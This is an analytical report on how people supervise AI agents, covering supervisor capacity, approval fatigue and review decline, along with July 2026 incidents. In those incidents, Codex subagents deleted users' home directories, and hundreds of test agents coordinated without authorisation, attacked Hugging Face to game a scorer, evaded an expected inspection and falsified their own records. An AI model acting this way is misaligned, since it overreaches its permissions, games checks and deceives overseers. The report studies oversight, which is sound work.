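In the main experiment on file reviews, 54.6 per cent of all runs ended in a misleading report. At that rate, the company would have a 79 per cent chance of finding the problem by reading two traces. If the problem affected one run in a hundred, the company would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding it by reading ten traces, and would have to read 299 to reach 95 per cent.

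Sampling can therefore find common kinds of false report without much effort, but it offers little protection against rare ones, and it can't protect a batch of payments whose trace nobody read. It also relies on intact records, and agents falsified some of theirs in an incident in July 2026.

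## How many agents one person can supervise

Someone has to read traces, answer approval requests and stop runs that go wrong, and one person can do this for only a limited number of agents. Engineers faced the same problem earlier with robots and have a simple formula for how many one operator can handle.

### A formula from robot operators

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number fan-out. Suppose a machine runs well unattended for N minutes and then needs A minutes of the operator's attention. It takes up a fraction A/(N + A) of her time, so the number of machines that fills her time completely is

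(N + A)/A = N/A + 1

If an agent works well for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 12/3 + 1 = 5 agents. After dealing with one agent, the supervisor has 12 minutes for the other four, at 3 minutes each, before the first one needs attention again.

This schedule has no slack. If she needs an extra minute each time to recall what an agent was doing, A rises to 4 and her capacity falls to four agents. Several agents may also need her at once, and if all five do, the last one waits 12 minutes. If both times vary randomly, with exponential distributions averaging 12 and 3 minutes, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of 3.7 minutes, with about one of the five agents waiting at any moment. An agent that pauses for approval only loses time during the wait, but one that carries on works unsupervised.

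The formula also assumes that the operator can tell when a machine needs attention. A stopped robot is easy to spot, but a subagent that issues a duplicate payment and reports "batch complete" gives no sign of the error. The operator has to check for such errors herself, so N becomes the longest time she is willing to leave one undiscovered, and A includes the time it takes to read a trace.

Delegation makes it harder to interpret a count of agents. Suppose the finance manager supervises five orchestrators with four subagents each, 25 agents in all, and spends 3 minutes on each orchestrator's report. If she also spends a minute on each subagent's trace, A rises from 3 to 7, and the formula gives 12/7 + 1, or about 2.7. She can then handle only two orchestrators and their eight subagents.

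The 2026 field data show how people behave when AI agents produce more than a person can check, but they don't include N or A for those agents.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, half of all turns (from when the agent starts working to when it stops) lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the longest turns grew quickly. Between October and January, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

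Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose over a similar span of experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action.

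That may be right, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. Users who approve actions one by one can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Above all, an interruption shows that a user noticed a problem, and nobody counted the turns that users should have interrupted but didn't. About 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which users can see without knowing whether the work is correct.

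People were also less involved in harder tasks. Among other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on the most complex. Claude classified the calls and couldn't see any review outside the agent's own input, so the true rates may be higher.

Anthropic's later experiment with paid testers gives a better idea of how attention changes over time. Early in a session, the testers refused about 17 per cent of the planted dangerous commands. After 50 or more earlier requests, they refused about 5 per cent. Part of this drop could be due to which testers reach 50 requests, since those who approve everything quickly get through more. But if fatigue is the main cause, someone supervising five agents would tire sooner, because they would reach the fiftieth request five times as fast as someone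 supervising one agent that sends requests at the same rate.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission. They may reject many plans because of taste rather than danger. Still, a plan arrives once per task and covers many actions, so a principal with little time probably gets more from reading it carefully than from answering fifty separate requests. She would still need another way to check whether the agents followed the plan.

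By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point stopped answering separate requests, either by using bypass mode or by telling Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic published this figure to argue for automatic review, which it sells as part of the product. Willison, a software developer who writes independently about these tools, agrees that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep a system safe.

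### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for failures of delegation in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They excluded tasks that were simply too hard for the agent and counted only cases where it had handled the job in a way the user didn't expect. The researchers first drew up 23 categories of failure. A language model then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and assigned each one to a category. These are the categories that bear most directly on supervision:

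| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it never took | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |
| Started needless subagents or gave them too much authority | 0.6% |

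The most common complaint, that agents get stuck in loops, affects the N in the formula, which counts only the time an agent runs well. A stuck agent can run unattended for hours, and a user who assumes it needs no help will overestimate how many agents she can manage. Supervising an agent can also take longer than doing the work by hand. One user wrote that checking most of the agent's actions made a job take several times longer.

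Only 42 of the 6,623 failures reported on Reddit concerned subagents. This doesn't show that such failures are rare, because many people never see their subagents, and those who notice a failure may not post about it. The researchers also showed written scenarios to 73 frequent users of agents, with 14 to 17 people rating each kind of failure. The share who had experienced each kind was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. The posts are good evidence that a kind of failure exists, but they can't show how common it is.

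In the survey, the failures people considered most serious were also those they thought hardest to notice. These included taking consequential steps without permission, falsely reporting that actions were completed, and delegating without authorisation. People rated needless questions among the least serious. These are opinions about scenarios, so they don't measure how often people miss real failures. If they are roughly right, though, a supervisor who waits for agents to attract her attention will spend her time on the less important problems.

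People who had experienced a failure considered it easier to notice than people who hadn't. Mittal and colleagues suggest that experience helps, but the result may also be circular, because people who didn't notice a failure would report never having had it. After a failure, one participant made a habit of reading the changes before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary.

### When output doubles and reviewers don't

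Software companies have long used pull requests, in which a developer proposes a change to the shared code and a colleague reviews it before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90 per cent of all pull requests to AI.

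Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

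If the shares and the totals start from the same baseline, about nine times as many pull requests went without any human review as before. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

In the formula's terms, the company raised the number of changes per reviewer by reducing A. An approval without comment may come from someone who read every line or from someone who couldn't judge the change, as with the uninformed approvals in Aghion and Tirole's model. The company measured success by merged pull requests, which reflected the gain in output but not the loss of review.

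Code quality doesn't seem to have dropped suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors didn't open bug fixes after AI-written changes more often than they opened new features. These coarse measures miss hidden defects and code that nobody at the company understands any more. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging, so at least some reviewers were still looking closely.

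The before-and-after comparison of reviews can't establish that AI caused the change, because late in the period the company chose to let software approve some pull requests. Other companies might hire reviewers or slow down instead. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, and He and colleagues consider its gains closer to an upper limit than to an average. The case is still a detailed example of how human review can decline while the usual statistics look good.

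Public code also often lacks visible review, though not necessarily for the same reason. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular projects. Agents also wrote 72 per cent of the review comments. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody read is probably below 61 per cent.

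*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. The review rate was typically about 8 points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use than the 80 per cent for other pull requests, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. For contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30 per cent. Agents can't account for the whole difference, because these contributors' rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in common use.

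### One engineer and 64 agents

One of the best-documented claims that one person can supervise many agents comes from Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude Code in May 2026 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The job took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that hand out tasks to agents. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. The rewrite added just over a million lines and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work.

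He can't have read all of it, since a million lines in 11 days is more than 60 lines a minute, day and night. With 64 agents at work, he could have given each less than a minute of attention an hour. Three kinds of checking made up for this.

For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another agent applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

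Ordinary software checked the results. Rust's compiler catches many memory-handling errors, and at one point it listed about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. Bun's existing test suite also had over a million individual checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions, and the agents' translation had to pass them on six platforms.

Sumner spent about three hours working out the translation rules with Claude, read the resulting guides, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he watched the workflows and read their output. He compared much of the code with the original, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and made sure that the tests were running and none were skipped. Then he tried the program and merged the change.

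When something went wrong, he usually changed the workflow instead of correcting the code. About two minutes into the main translation, agents began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's work, so he changed the workflow to forbid those commands. Later, agents made code compile by replacing functions with empty placeholders, so he gave the reviewers a rule for rejecting such workarounds. Each correction applied to every agent in a loop, so in effect he was supervising four loops.

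The translation still broke 19 things that are known to have worked before, all since fixed. Most of these regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary line sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of release versions, so the program worked only in debug versions. Two reviewers comparing the files side by side could easily miss that, particularly if both run on the same model as the writer.

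Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an early version of an Anthropic model. He is an expert judging his own project, and he had no comparison group. Outsiders can confirm parts of his account. Willison (2026) found that his own copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun that did not yet have a stable release, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code already ran on the new code.

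The case shows that one person can direct dozens of agents when an independent and nearly complete test of the result already exists. Every file in a translation has a correct answer, and Sumner could throw away a bad one before anyone used it. The finance manager has no suite of a million checks to test whether 31 bills are genuine, and she can't keep repeating the payments until they pass. She also didn't build the payment system, while Sumner had worked on Bun since its first line of code and knew where to look.

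### Thirty thousand agents at once

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents run at the same time on one of its internal platforms. Watching them would take about 6,000 people at any moment at five agents per person, or about 470 at Sumner's peak of 64. The figure covers only one company, which builds the agents itself, and does not show how many people supervise them or how much of the agents' work those people read.

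The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. People supervising many agents can read only a small sample of the traces and must leave the rest to other models, as investigators did after two incidents in July 2026.

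## Two incidents of July 2026 and what the records showed

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. The next day Matt Shumer, head of the AI startup OthersideAI, posted that GPT-5.6 Sol had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Xu and colleagues use the case to introduce *MasDrift*. In their account, Shumer had asked Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of his home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files.

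A day later, about 700 agents from an internal OpenAI test were attacking the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public evidence about the deletion is mostly users' posts and a short statement by OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack left more than a thousand long transcripts, and OpenAI let outside researchers read them, so the attack is a rare practical test of audit access.

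### A cleanup in the wrong directory

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Shumer was using Ultra, a highly autonomous Codex mode, when a reviewer subagent got the location of a folder wrong and ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Shumer stopped the process, but much of his data was already gone.

Willison (2026) reproduces a 16 July statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explaining how such deletions happen. Macs keep the location of the home directory in a setting called HOME. The model tried to point this setting at a temporary folder, then made what Sottiaux called an "honest mistake" and deleted the real home directory. If the change doesn't take effect, a command to delete whatever HOME points to will remove the user's own files.

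On this account, Shumer's case is a poor example of a limit getting lost in delegation, though Xu and colleagues use it as one. The subagent was apparently trying to delete something else. Repeating the user's exact words in its task description would probably not have helped, but a program that compared the folder in the command with the folder in the request would have caught the error.

Another developer, Joey Kudish, described an incident closer to a failed hand-off. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, he said that Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not requested. A subagent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish recovered the files from backups.

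### Where the permission came from

Shumer's subagent deleted files outside the project, so it must have had write access there. Xu and colleagues attribute the deletion to full access that the user's request had never authorised. Sottiaux instead emphasises Codex's settings, stating that deletions of this kind most commonly happen when it runs in full access mode without a sandbox or auto-review (in which a second agent checks risky actions).

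Both can be right, because the subagent was able to delete any of the user's files in full access mode, but a request to clean up one folder did not give it authority over other folders.

It is less clear who chose the setting. HotNews.ro's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* reports that Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, had told colleagues that Shumer was to blame for running the model with full access. (Sol deleted Lemos's own production database a few hours later.) However, one of OpenAI's repairs in August removed one way that full access mode could start unintentionally, so some users may have had it without choosing it. Sottiaux's statement covers several cases together and doesn't specify which applied to Shumer. Most likely the whole session had full access, whether or not he intended it, and the subagent inherited it.

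A subagent that reviews work needs to read files but rarely needs to delete them. Under Muruaga's rule, a subagent has only the permissions that both its parent and its role allow, so a reviewer with a read-only role could not have run the command even if its parent had full access.

The sandbox alone would probably have been enough. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex asks for approval before it edits files outside the current workspace. With auto-review on, the request goes to a separate subagent. OpenAI says this subagent receives the planned action and recent context, and can approve a high-risk action if the user has given sufficient authorisation. A careful reviewer would find no such authorisation here, but a careless one could repeat the mistake Claude Code's classifier once made when it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

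*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) had warned in April that full access mode "removes friction at the expense of oversight". It also explains that auto-review replaces the user's approval at the sandbox boundary. Switching off the sandbox removes that boundary, so the user probably loses auto-review as well.

### The warning beforehand and the repairs afterwards

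OpenAI had published Sol's system card two weeks before the release. *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026) repeats the card's warning, as reported by TechCrunch, that in coding work Sol tends to treat an action as permitted unless the user has clearly forbidden it, and that it can be careless about destructive actions outside the task. In OpenAI's simulations, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. HotNews.ro lists OpenAI's examples, which include deleting cloud data without asking.

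OpenAI therefore knew about the tendency, but a warning in a system card protects only users who read it and change their settings. It doesn't help someone who doesn't know that a subagent is running.

In July, Sottiaux announced new instructions for the model, more guidance towards safer permission modes, and additional safeguards in the harness. According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Decoder, Codex now checks the target of every deletion command before running it. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI instructed the model to stop reusing settings such as HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions, and gave the model further training. If it works as described, the target check is the most valuable of these measures because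 it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, whereas instructions and training only make the mistake less likely.

*Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a case on Windows in which instructions meant to prevent damage caused it. Codex mistakenly ran a data file as a program. The file contained Codex's own instructions, which included a command that deletes the home directory as an example of what never to do. The computer carried out that command. Codex had also suppressed error messages, so the run continued without any sign of trouble.

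Users have complained about deletions since the spring of 2026, when the complaints concerned an older model. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone reported losing 370 gigabytes of files outside the project directory. Users in the thread asked for deleted files to go to the recycle bin, and for a stop button that ends the running command and everything it has started. The recycle bin would help even a user who, like Shumer, notices the deletion too late to stop it.

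These cases show that a subagent can destroy files far outside its task during ordinary work, with no attacker involved, but they don't establish how often this happens. OpenAI investigated "a handful" of reports and, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, considers such deletions extremely rare. The risk depends on how many sessions those reports came from, and a count of complaints leaves out users who didn't complain. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* cautions that other variables could have contributed to what users saw.

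### Isolated agents that acquired a coordinator

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were separate agents, not subagents to which one parent had assigned parts of a task. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI intended them to run in parallel, isolated from one another and from the internet.

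METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour while working at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that by 13 July about 1,200 of the agents had found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

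The trouble began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers and put enormous effort into evading that check, but OpenAI's version didn't have one.

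Economists' models assume that people who expect an inspection behave better if they have something to lose. These agents cared about their scores, but expecting an inspection still didn't keep them to the rules. When a task has no honest solution, the threat of an inspection gives an agent a reason to mislead the inspector. A company that sets goals for its agents should therefore accept "this can't be done" as an answer.

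About ten hours after one agent had set up what became the main message board, another agent arrived and took over much of the coordination. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of the total during the periods when it was active. Its share fell from about 20 per cent at first to about 5 per cent by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. (With a sample of 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 50 per cent.)

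So agents that OpenAI had started as equals, with no connection to one another, formed a delegation chain several levels deep. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared resources, though some of their attempts to coordinate broke down in conflict. The coordinator also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had little budget left, and therefore little to lose, and urged them to try things that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help the others.

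No human had given the coordinator authority over the other agents, so it had none to pass on. Its assignments would have conferred no permissions in a system like DelegateGuard, but they worked because other agents chose to follow them. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate in certain settings could explain this, but training was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

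An auditor who grouped these agents by who had started them, as in the trace tree for the payment run, would have seen 1,200 unrelated entries, because the hierarchy existed only in the agents' messages. To know whom its agents actually take instructions from, a company therefore has to record messages between agents as well as official hand-offs, including messages between agents that aren't supposed to communicate.

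None of these numbers is a rate for ordinary work. The 1,200 were a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI started, and the conditions were unusual. The agents had hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. The incident shows that agents can form a working hierarchy without anyone's permission, but not how likely the finance manager's four subagents are to do so.

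### Who noticed, and what the records were worth

Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, was the first known to have detected it. It cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack. The following week, OpenAI said it had investigated and traced the intrusion to its own models. By 19 July, agents had compromised further parts of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Hugging Face's logs were the kind of source that oversight requires, because they belonged to another company and the agents had no part in writing them. But OpenAI can't rely on its victims to be vigilant, since a company with less capable security staff might have noticed much later.

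Some agents falsified parts of their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found evidence of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The falsifications they found were small and easy to recognise, but they can't rule out subtler ones. The true share is probably higher, because the AI program that searched the transcripts missed at least one case they already knew of.

In this incident the record of tool calls was unreliable. The agents' written reasoning was more revealing, because they often wrote openly about what they were doing and showed no interest in altering it afterward. The harness's list of tool calls normally deserves more trust than what a model writes about itself, but only while agents can't reach the software that produces the list. A company shouldn't count on the reasoning either, since a model could learn to guard what it writes there.

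Wijk and colleagues used a second set of records to check how complete their transcripts were. They took 100 messages at random and looked for the corresponding action in the transcripts. They estimated that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 per cent of the activity. They could not have made these estimates from the transcripts alone. The company with the payment run could do the same by choosing payments from the bank's records and checking that each one appears in an agent's trace.

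### The terms and cost of the inquiry

The three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days and invited them back twice.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Tokens they could process per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 285 | 40 million at first |
| 5–6 August | the same set | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 more, some of them duplicates | 400 million |

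OpenAI had picked the first set by searching for signs of the intrusion. The last set came from a simple search for every agent that had used the main communication channel. The difference mattered because, until the third visit, the researchers thought the coordinator's name referred to a phase of a project. If the inquiry had ended after two days, they might have described a crowd of cooperating agents and missed the most prominent coordinator.

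OpenAI gave them free API credits for access to its models, and they used roughly $400,000 worth. That is about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, although part of it went on analysing the messages. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so people could not have read them all. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and more than 60 working years for all of them.

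They therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large trees of subagents. Like the finance manager, the investigators relied on summaries from agents whose work they could check only in part. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

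Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Once, an analysis agent described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A second analysis agent's review suggested that even this description might be too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved the act. The investigators noticed no outright lies but weren't confident they would have detected them. They call their AI analysts "often-unreliable" and are less sure of their conclusions than they would be for an incident small enough to investigate by hand.

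A model from another developer would have been a better choice for at least part of the work, given the evidence that models from one family tend to share errors. But using one would have meant sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, which OpenAI would have had good reason to refuse.

A more basic objection to the terms is that OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the published text. The dates, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's investigation and remedies were adequate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue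 AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew attention on the day of publication to what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

The terms also gave readers some protection by letting the investigators describe the scope and conditions of their work and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They report that it hadn't, except where the text indicates otherwise. They took no payment apart from the credits. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others.

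Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement on practical grounds. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and an inquiry that makes a company regret its openness could discourage others from inviting anyone in after the next incident. They acknowledge that these concerns affected their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting, but they stand by their findings.

The defence is reasonable as long as companies can refuse access. A critical report on 1,300 transcripts is much more useful to the public than a principled refusal to read them, and OpenAI did hand over more data when the researchers pointed out gaps. But anyone who makes this defence also concedes the main objection to voluntary audits, that the auditor has an interest in being invited back. That interest probably affects tone and emphasis more than the numbers. An auditor with a legal right of access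 would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a byproduct of attempts to solve the evaluation, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, found that many agents were confident their tasks had no solution, and that the attack grew out of an effort to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI's wording suggests that the agents were overzealous in doing the job, while the investigators' findings point to organised cheating. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a stronger sandbox would contain both behaviours, but only honest scoring of impossible tasks would reduce the motive to cheat.

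After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model, which kept it from doing more damage but also prevented the investigators from testing it. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on the same day as the outside report, and acknowledged in it that its models had communicated through unauthorised channels and entered other organisations' systems. The plan in OpenAI's technical report covers changes to model training, evaluation and alignment auditing, and incident response, which the company is centralising. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to assess that plan or the controls that the agents had got past.
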